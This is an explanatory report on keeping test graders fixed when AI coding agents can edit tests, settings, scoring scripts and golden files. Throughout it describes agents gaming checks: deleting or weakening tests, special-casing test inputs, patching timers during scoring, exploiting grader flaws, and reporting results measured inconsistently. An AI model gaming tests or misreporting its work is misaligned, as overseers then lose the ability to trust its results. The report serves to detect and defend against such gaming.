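# Fixed graders in AI-assisted coding: checking that a gain is real when tests and golden data can be edited

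## What is a grader, and what does it mean to hold it fixed?

Programmers judge most software changes by running tests, which are short programs that call the code and compare its output with the expected result. An AI system that changes the code can usually edit the tests too, so a higher score may come from better code or from easier tests, and the score alone does not show which. One safeguard is a fixed grader. Before the work starts, the people in charge save a copy of the tests and everything else that produces the score. They then use that copy, unchanged, to score both the old code and the new.

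### A small case

pytest's *Get Started*, the introductory guide to a widely used testing tool for Python, contains an example short enough to follow in full. A function takes a number and returns that number plus one. A test calls the function with 3 and includes the line `assert func(3) == 5`. Such a line is an assertion: it sets the condition that must hold for the test to pass. pytest itself is a test runner, a program that finds the tests in a project, runs them and reports the results. Here it reports a failure, since the function returns 4.

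Suppose the developer wanted the function to add two and asks a coding agent to fix it. Anthropic, in its account of the coding benchmark SWE-bench, uses "agent" to mean an AI model plus the software scaffolding around it. A coding agent's scaffolding lets the model read files, edit them and run commands. The agent could change `x + 1` to `x + 2`. It could also leave the function alone, change the 5 in the test to a 4, and truthfully report that all tests pass, even though the function still adds one.

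*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) quotes a developer whose assistant, faced with failing tests, "just casually deleted my test file". In *Genie Wants to Leap*, the software engineer Kent Beck describes assistants that delete tests or fake implementations when a large restructuring becomes too complex for them.

On a shared project, the edit would next go into a pull request, a proposal to merge changes into another branch of the code, usually the main one. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes it as a place where collaborators discuss and review work before it is merged. Many teams also use continuous integration, in which developers often commit code to the shared repository and a server builds and tests each new version. The results appear in the pull request, and once every test passes, according to GitHub's *Continuous integration*, the change is ready for a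 colleague to review or merge. But the server normally runs the tests as they stand in the proposed version, so the altered assertion passes there too, and the reviewer sees passing tests.

Some tests take their expected value from a golden file, a stored output that the test treats as correct. Jest, a JavaScript testing tool, calls such a file a snapshot. According to Jest's *Snapshot Testing*, the first run of a test writes the file, later runs compare their output with it, and the `--updateSnapshot` option regenerates the files for all failing snapshot tests at once. Jest's documentation treats a snapshot as part of the test, like the value in any other assertion. Regenerating a snapshot is therefore the same kind of edit as changing the 5 to a 4, except that one command can do it for hundreds of tests.

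### The score has two inputs

The grader is everything that turns a piece of code into a score: the tests, the expected outputs, the settings, the scoring scripts and the environment in which they all run. The definition is this wide because a change to any of these parts can turn a failure into a pass. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, catalogues such changes. Some alter the standard of correctness by weakening assertions, changing golden files or marking tests to be skipped. Others alter the harness, which prepares the environment, runs the tests and records the result. These include edits to timeouts, retries, the pinned versions of other software, and the rule that selects which tests run.

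Write *S*(*c*, *g*) for the score that code *c* receives under grader *g*, for instance the share of tests passed. Let *c*₀ and *g*₀ be the code and the grader before the agent starts, and *c*₁ and *g*₁ what it leaves behind. Someone who runs the tests before and after the work, in whatever state they find them, measures

*S*(*c*₁, *g*₁) − *S*(*c*₀, *g*₀).

Both inputs may differ between the two terms, so the difference cannot be credited to the code. With the grader held fixed, the comparison becomes

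*S*(*c*₁, *g*₀) − *S*(*c*₀, *g*₀),

and only the code differs. In the small case the agent never touched the function, so *c*₁ is the same as *c*₀. The naive comparison gives 1 − 0 = 1, a complete success. The fixed one gives 0 − 0 = 0. Where an agent has changed both code and grader, further re-scoring can divide the gain between them.

Benchmark builders use the same logic to check a grader before any agent sees the task. The Qwen Team makes training tasks from real pull requests that fixed a bug. Its pipeline separates each pull request's code changes from its test changes, then builds a grader that includes the new tests. The pipeline accepts the grader only if the unrepaired code fails and the repaired code passes. In the notation, *S*(*c*₀, *g*) must be 0 and *S*(*c*\*, *g*) must be 1 for the same *g*, where *c*\* is the human fix.

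The notation works only if the same code under the same grader always gets the same score. This can fail by accident. Jest's documentation describes a clock component whose output changes with the time of day, so its snapshot differs on every run, and recommends replacing the real clock with a constant. A grader that depends on the date, a random number or whichever version of a library the server downloaded that morning is not fixed, even if nobody has edited it.

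### Three ways to an unearned pass

A score is useful as a stand-in for something harder to measure. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives passing tests as a proxy for working code, and describes reward hacking as an unintended strategy that scores highly on such a proxy. This report uses the term for any way of raising a measured score that defeats the purpose of the measure. Its three main forms in coding differ in which input of *S*(*c*, *g*) the agent manipulates.

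Tampering is a change to the grader that raises the score without bringing the code closer to its specification. With special-casing, the agent leaves the grader unchanged and writes code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. Answer leakage occurs when the agent obtains the known solution or the hidden test data instead of working out the answer.

| Route | In the small case | Does the original grader catch it? |
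|---|---|---|
| Tampering | The test now expects 4 | Yes: the function still returns 4, and the original test wants 5 |
| Special-casing | The function returns 5 if the input is 3, and otherwise adds one | No: the original test passes |
| Answer leakage | The agent finds the finished function online and copies it | No: the original test passes |

Special-casing and leaked answers get past a fixed grader for different reasons. Special-cased code is wrong and fails on any other input, such as a test that calls the function with 10 and expects 12. Held-out tests are meant to catch this. They check the same specification as the visible tests, which the agent can read and run while it works, but the agent never sees them. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case, a 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a lookup table of the test inputs. A leaked answer may be good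 code that would pass the held-out tests too, but the score is then no longer reliable evidence of the agent's ability. That matters a great deal to someone running a benchmark and sometimes very little to someone who just needs a bug fixed.

Logs from real evaluations support the table. In November 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, published the results of a search through its own evaluation logs. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source projects, models edited test files to change expected outputs or skip failing tests. This gained them nothing, because the scoring system restores the original test files before grading. Special-casing and leakage did raise scores. OpenAI's o4-mini passed five of 498 tasks by adding logic aimed at the test cases or removing checks from the code, and o3 passed two after reading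 a newer version of the library in which the bug was already fixed. The numbers are small, but CAISI warns that its search tool may have missed cases.

Some exploits do not fit neatly into one category. Zhong and colleagues found models that returned an object in place of a number, with its equality operator rewritten so that any comparison came out true. This leaves the grader unchanged, so it is closest to special-casing, although the code does not recognise any particular input. They also cite a case in which o3 replaced the system's time function while the scoring program was running. That alters the environment, and so the grader, without changing any of the grader's files. A clean copy of the tests does not prevent this, so the grader also has to stay fixed while it runs, which usually means keeping it out of reach of the code it is testing.

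*FrogNano* (2026), a paper on training a small coding agent, draws similar distinctions. It has separate codes for harness tampering, for narrow special-case fixes and for obtaining the content of hidden tests. Another code covers a new test that the agent writes and presents as validation even though the test cannot fail. That code alone never leads to a verdict of hacking, which is sensible because such a test misleads readers of the agent's report but leaves the tests that decide the score unchanged.

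None of these definitions requires the agent to have intended to deceive. NIST likewise holds that a solution that violates the evaluator's intent makes an evaluation's measurement invalid, regardless of what the model understood. It adds that loopholes make comparisons unfair because they penalise models that keep to the spirit of the task.

### Why agents made the problem larger

Human programmers could always edit a failing test, and some did. Coding agents have increased the scale of the problem, partly because they can typically write to the whole repository they work on, including its tests and settings. Zhong and colleagues gave their agents full read and write access for this reason, noting that unit tests are commonly accessible in real software engineering.

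Agents also work in a loop, writing code, running the tests, reading the failures and trying again, often many times without a person watching. Each round gives them another chance to find a genuine fix or a shortcut. When Zhong and colleagues allowed several submissions with feedback instead of one, the average pass rate rose from 80% to 83% on ordinary tasks, and from 33% to 38% on tasks that could be passed only by cheating because their tests contradicted each other. Cheating rates vary widely by agent, from 11.2% to 77.9% overall across the nine that *CheatBench* (2026) tested, on tasks that go beyond coding.

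The volume of code can also outgrow human review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose management had set a target of doubling output with AI. By April 2026, the number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the pool of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a written comment from a human fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers made up for much of the decline. The pattern was milder in open-source AI projects, where *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points.

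The rate at which developers reverted changes stayed flat at that company, so thinner review did no damage that was visible in coarse measures. The share of pull requests merged also held roughly steady, but He and colleagues put little weight on it because the standard for merging changes when review becomes lenient or automated. This is the same problem as with *S*(*c*₁, *g*₁), except that the grader is the reviewers instead of the tests.

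With fewer people reading the code, more depends on the tests. Zhao and colleagues write that oversight "collapses onto a single surface: the automated test suite". If the agent can edit the test suite, it may control the last independent check on its work.

### Most grader edits need no excuse

A grader edit is any change to the grader made along with the change being graded. Good programmers make such edits all the time, so it would be wrong to forbid agents to touch the grader as a general rule. A developer who fixes a bug normally adds a test for it, and the bug fixes from which the Qwen Team builds its tasks each came with a change to the tests. Requirements also change. In Jest's example, a developer deliberately points a link to a new address, so the old snapshot no longer matches and should be updated.

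Tests also contain mistakes. One faulty task that the Qwen Team collected has a five-word instruction about deleting a dataset, but its test requires a misspelled output message, so code that spells the message correctly fails. In another, the instruction is about a package that will not import when an optional component is missing, but the tests check unrelated physics calculations, so fixing the bug does not change the result. An agent would pass these tests by reproducing the typo or ignoring the request.

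Researchers who count tampering therefore have to decide how to classify honest corrections. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts every edit to test assertions or expected values as hacking, whatever its outcome, but does not count reading the tests. This rule is easy to apply, because comparing the files is enough to detect an edit, and it matches the written policy that some agents in the experiment received. In ordinary development, it would also count an engineer's correction of the typo as hacking.

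Even in the small case, the pytest failure message shows only that 4 is not 5, without indicating which number is wrong. If the developer had wanted a function that adds one, changing the test to expect 4 would have been the correct fix, and the edit would have been identical. Re-scoring with the original grader shows that the pass depends on the edit. Whether the edit was right depends on the specification, so someone has to know what the function was meant to do.

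## How can edits to tests and configuration raise a score without better code?

Version control records each change to a project as a diff, a line-by-line list of what was added and removed, so tampering usually leaves a trace that a reviewer can find. But nearly every such edit also has a legitimate use, and the legitimate edit may differ from tampering only by a comment. The part of the grader that an edit changes determines how it affects the score and how easy it is to spot.

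### Edits to the tests

The simplest edit is to delete a failing test. If nine out of ten tests pass, the score is 90%, and deleting the failing one raises it to 100%. The diff shows a block of removed lines in a test file, and the runner reports one test fewer. Developers legitimately delete tests when they remove a feature, but then the same diff also removes the feature's code. A lost test is harder to notice in a large reorganisation that moves dozens of tests between files, because the reviewer has to check that each one reappears.

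In most test tools, a programmer can add one line to skip a test or to mark it as expected to fail, so that its failure no longer fails the run. The test stays in the file, which makes the edit look milder than a deletion, although the effect on the score is usually the same. Teams have a good reason to skip flaky tests, which can pass or fail on the same code. A careful team quarantines such a test by adding the marker with a reason and a ticket number, so that someone repairs the test later. An expected-failure marker can document a known bug in the same way. A marker with no explanation is much more suspicious on a test that passed reliably until this change.

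A weakened assertion still runs, so the number of tests stays the same. Take the earlier function that should add two but adds one:

```python
# before
assert func(3) == 5

# after
assert func(3) is not None
```

Suppose a test expects 5, the function returns 4, and someone replaces the assertion with one that only checks that the function returned something. The test now passes, but it would also pass for 400 or a line of text. Changing the 5 to a 4 would at least have left a test that fails if the result changes again. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) includes this swap of a meaningful assertion for a trivial one in its taxonomy of reward hacks. In the diff, one line replaces a similar one. A loose check may be reasonable for a function that returns a random identifier, because nobody can know the exact value in advance.

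Agents also write weak assertions when they have no failing test to get past. *SWE Atlas* (2026) graded tests that agents had written by breaking the code and checking whether the tests then failed, and often they did not. In one mail program task, the agent's tests still passed after a function was replaced with one that did nothing. The reference tests caught the fault because they checked the consequences, for example that deleting messages reduced the mailbox from three messages to one. A weak assertion in a new test may therefore only be poor work, but tampering is a more likely explanation when it replaces a strong assertion that was failing.

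Numerical tests have a tolerance, the largest difference from the expected value that still counts as correct. If a developer raises it from 0.001 to 0.1, a result that is off by 0.05 starts to pass, and the diff shows one changed number. A wider tolerance can be right when a project moves to a new platform, because processors and libraries can round results differently. The developer can then measure the difference and widen the tolerance for that platform only.

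Tidying output before comparing it has a similar effect. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (2026) describes a change to jsoup, a Java library for handling web pages, that altered the formatting of its output. Three agent set-ups correctly updated the expected text in the three tests that broke. Another outdated test used a helper function that stripped line breaks before the comparison, so it kept passing and none of the set-ups updated it. Such helpers are common and often sensible, but adding one to a failing test removes part of what the test checks.

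The jsoup updates were correct because the behaviour was supposed to change. When a known correct fix exists, *FrogNano* distinguishes such updates from weakened tests by checking whether the fix removes the same behaviour. In one task from the mathematics library SymPy, the official fix deletes an error message for calls to a minimum or maximum function without arguments, so an agent that replaces the test for the error with a test for an infinite value has updated the test correctly. Everyday development has no official fix, so the reviewer has to rely on the written requirement.

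An edit can also leave the assertion unchanged and catch the error it raises. In Python, a failed assertion raises an error, and the runner records a failure when that error reaches it. If the test catches the error and ignores it, the runner records a pass. The diff shows new lines around the assertion, which a reviewer who searches only for deleted assertions will miss. CAISI found models suppressing warnings and exceptions in the test files of SWE-bench Verified. The guidelines in *TestJack* (2026), a work on auditing coding benchmarks, rate swallowed exceptions in the harness as critical. Some tests need to catch errors, such as a test that checks whether a function rejects bad input. A sound test of this kind fails if the error does not occur.

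Programs also contain assertions outside the tests. CAISI describes a task in which one failed whenever certain keys and values overlapped. The bug report suggested removing the duplicates. OpenAI's o4-mini commented out the assertion instead, and its solution passed. The model changed only the product code, so this was not a grader edit.

A test can replace part of the program with a stand-in, called a mock. For example, a test of an online shop should not charge a real credit card, so it uses a fake bank that always approves the payment. But a mock makes a test useless if it replaces the component that the test is supposed to check. If a test of the price calculator uses a fake calculator that always returns the right price, it will pass even if the real calculator is wrong. A reviewer can see the new mock in the diff, but has to check whether it replaces the component being tested.

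Coding agents add mocks to tests more often than other contributors do. According to *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026), 36% of agents' commits to test files add mocks, compared with 26% of other commits. Within the same repositories, the figures are 36% and 28%, so differences between projects explain only a little of the gap. These figures count all mocks, many of which are harmless.

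An edit to a test file is, by itself, weak evidence that an agent raised its score without improving the code. In the experiments of *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), agents edited test files in 445 of 504 steps because the task asked for new tests. The author therefore screened for narrower signs: assertion lines removed from an existing test file, an added skip marker, or code that passed the agent's tests but failed the original ones. The screen found no added skip markers and no code that passed only the agent's version of the tests.

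### Edits to the settings

Settings files control which tests run and what counts as a pass. A single line can affect the whole suite, and a reviewer who looks only at test files will miss it. Some settings configure other tools that check the code. A coverage tool measures the share of the code that the tests execute, a linter looks for suspicious patterns, and a type checker looks for mismatches such as text where a number belongs. Many projects reject a change if any of these tools reports a problem.

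| Edit | Trace in the diff | Why the score moves | Legitimate version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowing which tests run | A changed folder or name pattern in the test runner's settings | The runner never starts the failing tests | Slow tests move to a nightly run |
| Lowering a coverage threshold | A smaller number in the coverage settings | The same coverage now clears the bar | The team deletes well-tested old code, so the percentage falls |
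| Silencing a linter or type checker | A new exclusion in the tool's settings, or an "ignore" comment in the code | The tool stops reporting the fault | The tool objects to correct code, and a comment explains why |
| Letting a failed step count as passed | A changed option in the continuous integration file | The server reports success whatever the step finds | The team tries out a new check before making it compulsory |
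| Adding retries | A number in the runner's settings, or a marker on the test | One pass in several attempts is enough | The test depends on an unreliable outside service, and the team logs every retry |

Lowering a coverage threshold can be fair. Suppose the tests execute 800 of a program's 1,000 lines, exactly the 80% the project requires. A developer then deletes 200 covered lines of obsolete code. The tests now execute 600 of 800 lines, or 75%, so the change fails the check even though the remaining code is tested as much as before. Lowering the threshold to 75% is reasonable here. If the developer had instead added 200 lines without tests, coverage would have dropped to 67%, and lowering the threshold would hide a gap in testing. In both cases, the edit changes the same number in the configuration file. Coverage is also a weak measure, because it counts lines that ran whether or not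 an assertion checked the result. The agent's tests in the mail program executed the function but gave the same result for a working version and a broken one.

Retries are harmless when a test fails because of a brief network fault, but they can hide an intermittent bug. If a bug makes a test fail on half of its runs, then with three retries the test fails only if all four attempts fail, which has a probability of 0.5⁴, or about 6%. The test now passes about 94% of the time, even though the bug is as common as before. Raising a test's time limit can similarly hide code that is too slow. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection* also includes this edit in its taxonomy, although a team that moves its tests to a slower server may have to raise its limits.

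Some edits to settings appear in files that have no obvious connection with testing. *TDFlow* (2025) counts runner settings that narrow the scope of the tests as signs of cheating, along with environment variables (values that the operating system passes to a program) that switch checks off. Such a variable may be set in a start-up script. Since agents also have good reasons to edit configuration files, *FrogNano* counts such an edit as harness tampering only if it changes which tests the runner finds or selects, or how assertions behave. Restoring the original test files before grading leaves some settings files unchanged, so edits to them can still affect the score.

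Tampering does not always succeed. The Qwen Team reviewed runs by one of its own models in an environment it had already hardened against some shortcuts. *The Verification Horizon* reports that the model tampered with the tests' standard of correctness in 3.69% of runs and with the harness in 8.25%. It solved 60% of tasks overall, but only 47% in the runs where it tampered with the standard and 41% in those where it tampered with the harness. One plausible reason is that the model tampered when it was already stuck on a hard task, though a correlation cannot establish that.

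### Edits to the scoring code

Many graders also run a script that turns raw results into a final score. An edit to this script can change the score even if every test result stays the same.

An edit can raise a score by changing the metric. Suppose a new compiler halves one program's running time and doubles another's, giving ratios of 0.5 and 2. Their ordinary average is 1.25, an apparent slowdown of 25%. Their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 1, which suggests no change. Switching to the geometric mean changes one line of the script and removes the apparent slowdown. The switch may also be right, since the geometric mean is a common choice for ratios. A developer who switches for that reason will apply it to the old results as well.

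The timer is an obvious target in speed benchmarks. The speedup is the old running time divided by the new one, so it grows without limit as the recorded new time approaches zero. In the best-known case, from 2025, METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could pose catastrophic risks, tested early versions of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. One task was to speed up a kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics chip (GPU). In 5 of 24 attempts, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring function. OpenAI writes in its system card, a safety report on the two models, that the methods included patching over the calls to the timing functions so that they recorded a minimal running time. Such a patch may leave the grader's own files unchanged.

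METR counted successful reward hacks as zero when it calculated o3's overall score. It found attempted reward hacks in roughly 1% of o3's task attempts, so the kernel task was far from typical. When METR evaluated GPT-5 later that year, it used AI to review the model's reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) states that this review detected many cases of cheating.

Developers often have good reasons to change timing code. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) reports that a solution's place in a speed ranking could shift by up to 74 percentage points between reruns of the same code. A developer might respond by timing more runs of each program and taking the median. That edit changes the same part of the script as tampering would, but it makes the measurement steadier and doesn't inherently favor the new code.

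The other well-known case of 2025 involved a flaw that was already in the grader. Sakana AI announced an "AI CUDA Engineer", a system that used language models to write faster GPU kernels, and claimed that the kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary code in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. Outside analysts could not confirm the speedups. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports the company's admission that its system had exploited a memory flaw in the grader, which sometimes let it avoid the check for correct results.

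*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a weakness of this type in KernelBench, a public set of kernel-writing tasks. The benchmark ran the reference solution before the submitted kernel, so a submission could copy the finished answer instead of computing it. This is answer leakage, so the fix is to change the grader.

Sakana AI did change it. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, September 2025) presented a new benchmark that tests each kernel with varied inputs and starting conditions and measures time in several ways. The team also ran a new version of its system on 200 KernelBench tasks and found kernels with false speedups of 50 to 120 times. When they left out the tasks with known flaws, the average speedup fell from 3.13 to 1.49. A later paper by other researchers,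 *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026), used the company's original archive of about 30,000 kernels. For each of 59 problems, they reviewed the fastest supposedly correct kernel for gaming and moved on to the next fastest if it failed.

Lange and colleagues left out the flawed tasks, which lowered their own score, but leaving out data can also raise a score. A program that is 90% accurate on each of four datasets and 40% accurate on a fifth averages 80%, or 90% without the fifth. The diff may show only a shorter list of file names. Removing a corrupted file is legitimate, provided that the old code is also scored without it.

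Such a difference can arise without any sign of deceit. In *CompCert4Lean*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had AI agents improve a compiler, the software that turns source code into a program a computer can run, so that the resulting programs would run faster. One agent, running DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, worked on two versions of the compiler. Its summary for one version left out one of 29 small test programs and used different settings for a standard set of larger benchmarks. Its report on the other used its own timing method. The researchers therefore remeasured every version the agent had kept, using the same 39 workloads and the same procedure. One version could not compile the database program SQLite, so they gave it no overall score rather than average the remaining workloads.

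Wang and colleagues' tables also show how much the measuring procedure matters. The same unimproved compiler appears in three sets of measurements, and the running time of its programs, relative to those of the original compiler, is 0.982, 0.968 and 1.004. For the first figure they used archived timings of the original compiler, and for the third they timed it afresh. The lowest and highest figures differ by 3.6 percentage points, which is more than the 2.5 points that another model, Kimi K3.1, gained on the same compiler over its whole campaign, from 1.004 to 0.979.

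## How can updated golden files and reference data make a wrong result pass?

The archived timings in the compiler experiment are a stored reference, a result saved as the standard for later comparisons. Golden files are stored references for a program's output. They save programmers from typing out every expected value, but they also let anyone replace the expected value with whatever the program now produces.

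### How a golden file works

A developer saves the program's output for a fixed input in a golden file, much like a Jest snapshot, and each later test run compares the new output with that file. If the two differ, the test fails and the tool prints the difference. The developer can then fix the code if the change was a mistake, or update the file if it was intentional (Fujita, Tomizawa and colleagues, *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing*, 2026).

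Comparing output with a golden file cannot show whether the old or new output is right, because the file only records what the program did when someone saved it. TensorFlow's guide to golden tests says it is sometimes unclear whether a change in the output is expected. It usually recommends an ordinary test of a specific, documented property instead, but recommends golden tests for things like error messages and generated code.

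Suppose a shop's program prints an invoice for an item that costs 100.00, with 8% tax. The golden file contains:

```text
Subtotal  100.00
Tax         8.00
Total     108.00
```

A coding agent reorganises the pricing code and accidentally drops the tax. The program now prints a total of 100.00, so the test correctly fails. The agent then runs the update command, which overwrites the golden file with the new output. On the next run, the test passes because the output matches the file, even though the total still leaves out the tax.

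The update would have made any other mistake pass too. Let *c*(*x*) be the output of code *c* on input *x*, and let *r* be the stored reference. The test passes if *c*(*x*) = *r*. Accepting the output of the new code, *c*₁, sets *r* to *c*₁(*x*), so the next run checks whether *c*₁(*x*) = *c*₁(*x*). That is true of any program that gives the same output each time, even if the total is 7.00 or the invoice is blank. The new code still fails against the original file, because 100.00 is not 108.00.

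If a developer later notices the missing tax and restores it, the program prints 108.00 and the test fails because the golden file is still wrong. An agent told to make every test pass might then remove the tax again.

Deleting the golden file can have the same effect as updating it. Fujita and colleagues point out that when a snapshot is missing, Jest stores the current output and checks nothing. An agent that deletes the invoice file and reruns the test ends up with the same wrong file without using the update command.

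Developers can also accept a bug by accident. Suppose the shop adopts a new date format, which changes all 300 of its stored invoices, and the same pull request drops the tax from 12 of them. One update command rewrites all 300 files, and the 12 wrong totals are hard to spot among the new dates. Jest's documentation warns developers to fix any real bugs before regenerating snapshots, since the command would otherwise record the buggy behaviour. It also describes how to update fewer snapshots at a time, either by limiting the update to tests whose names match a pattern or by stepping through the failures one by one.

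Some agents have instructions to consider such updates. *Catching Developers in the Flow* (2026) describes an automatic repair agent at Google that attempted to fix 781,874 code changes with failing tests, from 36,479 developers. Its prompt includes the advice that a fix "might involve updating expected values in tests based on log diffs". This advice is reasonable when the developer meant to change the output, but following it on the invoice would produce the wrong fix.

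Forbidding updates causes the opposite mistake. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) reports that developers often complained that a repair agent had undone their change, or edited the source code, when it should have updated the test. According to the paper, nobody can know in advance in production whether the code or the test needs fixing. The team added a check that marks down patches that look like they reverse the developer's change, and a setting that lets the agent edit some tests.

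Even a correct update to a golden file may not show much about whether a change achieves its purpose. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,262 fixes that agents proposed to make software faster. When OpenAI's Codex adapted existing tests, it mostly regenerated golden files, and 44 of its 70 adaptations were in a single repository. In one case, Codex made a programming language use specialised instructions for whole numbers and decimals, and updated six golden files to show the new instruction names. The files confirm that the new instructions appear, but no test measures whether they run faster, even though a count of pull requests with test changes would include this one.

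### What snapshot tests catch, and the work of reviewing them

Fujita and colleagues also measured how much snapshot tests contribute. They found 340 repositories that used Jest's snapshots among 13,256 popular JavaScript repositories. They ran each project's tests without the snapshot tests, then with only the snapshot tests, then with all the tests.

Besides statement coverage, the researchers measured the mutation score, which is the share of small artificial bugs, called mutants, that make the tests fail or hang when added to the code. They could measure coverage in 249 of the repositories but mutation scores in only 51, mainly because mutation testing can start only if every test passes.

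| Tests run | Median coverage, 249 repositories | Median mutation score, 51 repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Other tests only | 69.9% | 28.8% |
| Snapshot tests only | 59.6% | 22.2% |
| Both together | 86.7% | 36.5% |

Within a repository, the median share of code that only the snapshot tests reached was 4.4%. The rise in coverage from 69.9% to 86.7% is larger because it compares the medians of two distributions. Snapshot tests added more to bug detection. A median of 9.5% of the mutants were caught only by snapshot tests, 9.9% only by other tests, and 12.4% by both, so each kind finds many faults that the other misses.

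A dropped tax is an arithmetic error. Snapshot tests caught a median of 1.5% of arithmetic mutants, compared with 31.6% for other tests, but the study doesn't establish that snapshots are bad at catching these errors. The median repository had only five such mutants, and the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for comparing 16 types of bug.

All these figures assume that the stored snapshots stay the same while the code changes. If a developer accepted the new output after each planted bug, the snapshot tests would catch none of the bugs. The tests' value in practice depends on what people do after a failure, which the mutation scores do not measure.

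The same study invited 1,159 developers to take a survey and received 60 usable responses, mostly from people with more than ten years of programming experience. In response to an open question about difficulties, 28.3% said results were hard to review, 21.7% mentioned false alarms, and 16.7% mentioned overlooking problems or updating snapshots by accident. One developer wrote that large snapshots end up "ignored or updated without thought". But another 16.7% named easy updating as a benefit.

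These percentages count people who raised a problem unprompted, so they don't measure how often bad updates happen. The low response rate may also have overrepresented developers with strong opinions. Still, there are many opportunities for a bad update. Fujita and colleagues cite their earlier finding that 8.2% of commits in projects with snapshots update a snapshot file.

### Other references that can absorb a fault

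When a team first runs a linter on an old project, it may report hundreds of warnings, so many teams save the list as a baseline and reject only changes that add to it. Suppose the baseline has 40 warnings and an agent's code adds three. Regenerating the baseline produces a list of 43, and the check passes with the three new problems still in the code. Teams have a good reason to regenerate the baseline after they fix old warnings, but the list should then get shorter.

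A performance baseline stores an earlier running time, usually with some allowance for noise. If the allowance is 10%, a change that makes the program 9% slower passes. As long as the baseline stays at the original time, the total slowdown can't exceed 10% without failing the test. But if the team resets the baseline after every change, ten such changes can all pass, and the program then takes about 2.4 times as long to run (1.09¹⁰).

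A test's time limit can also be too loose from the start. Qi and colleagues describe a test that GitHub's Copilot added along with a speed improvement. It allowed 100 milliseconds for a job that the old code did in about 0.041 milliseconds, so it passed with or without the improvement and would fail only if the code became more than 2,000 times slower.

Tests of programs that use an outside service often replay a recorded network reply, which makes them fast and repeatable. Editing the recording changes the code's input rather than the expected output. Suppose a payment service sends the price in a field called `amount`, but an agent's code looks for `total`. If the agent renames the field to `total` in the recording, the test passes, but the program fails when it contacts the real service. Recording a new reply would expose the mistake. A new recording can also be wrong, for instance if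 the service returns an error during recording and the test stores it as the normal reply.

In machine learning, the stored references are labels, the answers that a test set treats as correct. People often produce them by reviewing a model's suggestions, because this seems quicker than starting from nothing. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested how this affects the model's score. Crowdworkers assigned themes to 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York. Five people read each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

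GPT-4 had an average F1 score of 0.47 against the labels of crowdworkers who worked unaided. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed themes and wrong ones.) The same GPT-4 answers scored 0.79 against the labels of other crowdworkers, who saw GPT-4's suggestions before deciding. The score rose because the reference labels had moved towards the model's answers. Llama's score rose similarly, from 0.44 to 0.79. The task was subjective and the unaided workers often disagreed, so some of the assisted labels may have been better, but they were no longer an independent check on the model that had suggested them.

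Correcting labels can inflate a score even if every correction is right. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) studied a set of difficult images with many wrong labels. When the researchers added correct answers but kept accepting the old ones, the best model's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. On images whose labels they had fully corrected, so that the old wrong answers no longer counted, its accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model gained credit for 26% of its former errors but lost credit for 13% of its former successes. A team that looks for bad labels only among its model's failures would miss those losses.

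### When an optimiser learns from a wrong reference

A wrong label does more damage when a program uses the score to decide what to change next. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) describes several months of running such systems, mostly for reviewing contracts. One language model does the task by following a prompt, which takes the place of the code in the earlier examples. Another model, the optimiser, rewrites the prompt, and the system keeps the new version if it scores well.

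The contract labels came from human reviewers, but the program that loaded them had a bug. It labelled a clause as compliant whenever a certain piece of text was missing from the record, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation. When the agent correctly reported that one agreement lacked mandatory tax clauses, the system counted the report as a false alarm. To fix this supposed error, the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the prompt, which raised the score but made the agent worse at its job.

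A fixed grader protects against an agent changing the reference to match bad code, as happened with the invoice. It would not have helped in Wahi's case, because the reference label was already wrong and the optimiser changed good instructions to match it.

The other incident began in a part of the harness that nobody had thought affected the score. An optimiser was tuning a model that rated code quality from 1 to 5, and the measure of success was the average distance from a set of reference ratings. One new prompt replaced all the scoring instructions with a placeholder, so the model wrote ordinary prose with no ratings. The harness could not parse this and silently entered a 3 for everything. A constant 3 happened to be closer to the reference ratings than the original model's scattered 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system chose the broken prompt.

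Scoring unreadable answers as zero would have prevented this, but it can also fail correct answers. In another of Wahi's examples, a new prompt asked for a list instead of the usual format. The answers were right, but the scoring script crashed on them.

Wahi responded with five layers of guardrails:

- Agents run in a sandbox, an isolated environment in which they cannot reach stored answers.
- The models that diagnose failures and draft new prompts have no tools and keep no memory between rounds.
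- Mechanical checks limit the size of each edit, look for added instructions to read files or run commands, and confirm that the prompt still produces the agreed format. A language model also reviews each edit, but it cannot overrule a failed check.
- In the larger test sets, the system hides some cases from the optimiser for the whole run.
- Each test set includes a canary case, whose stored answer is deliberately wrong, so a perfect score triggers an investigation.

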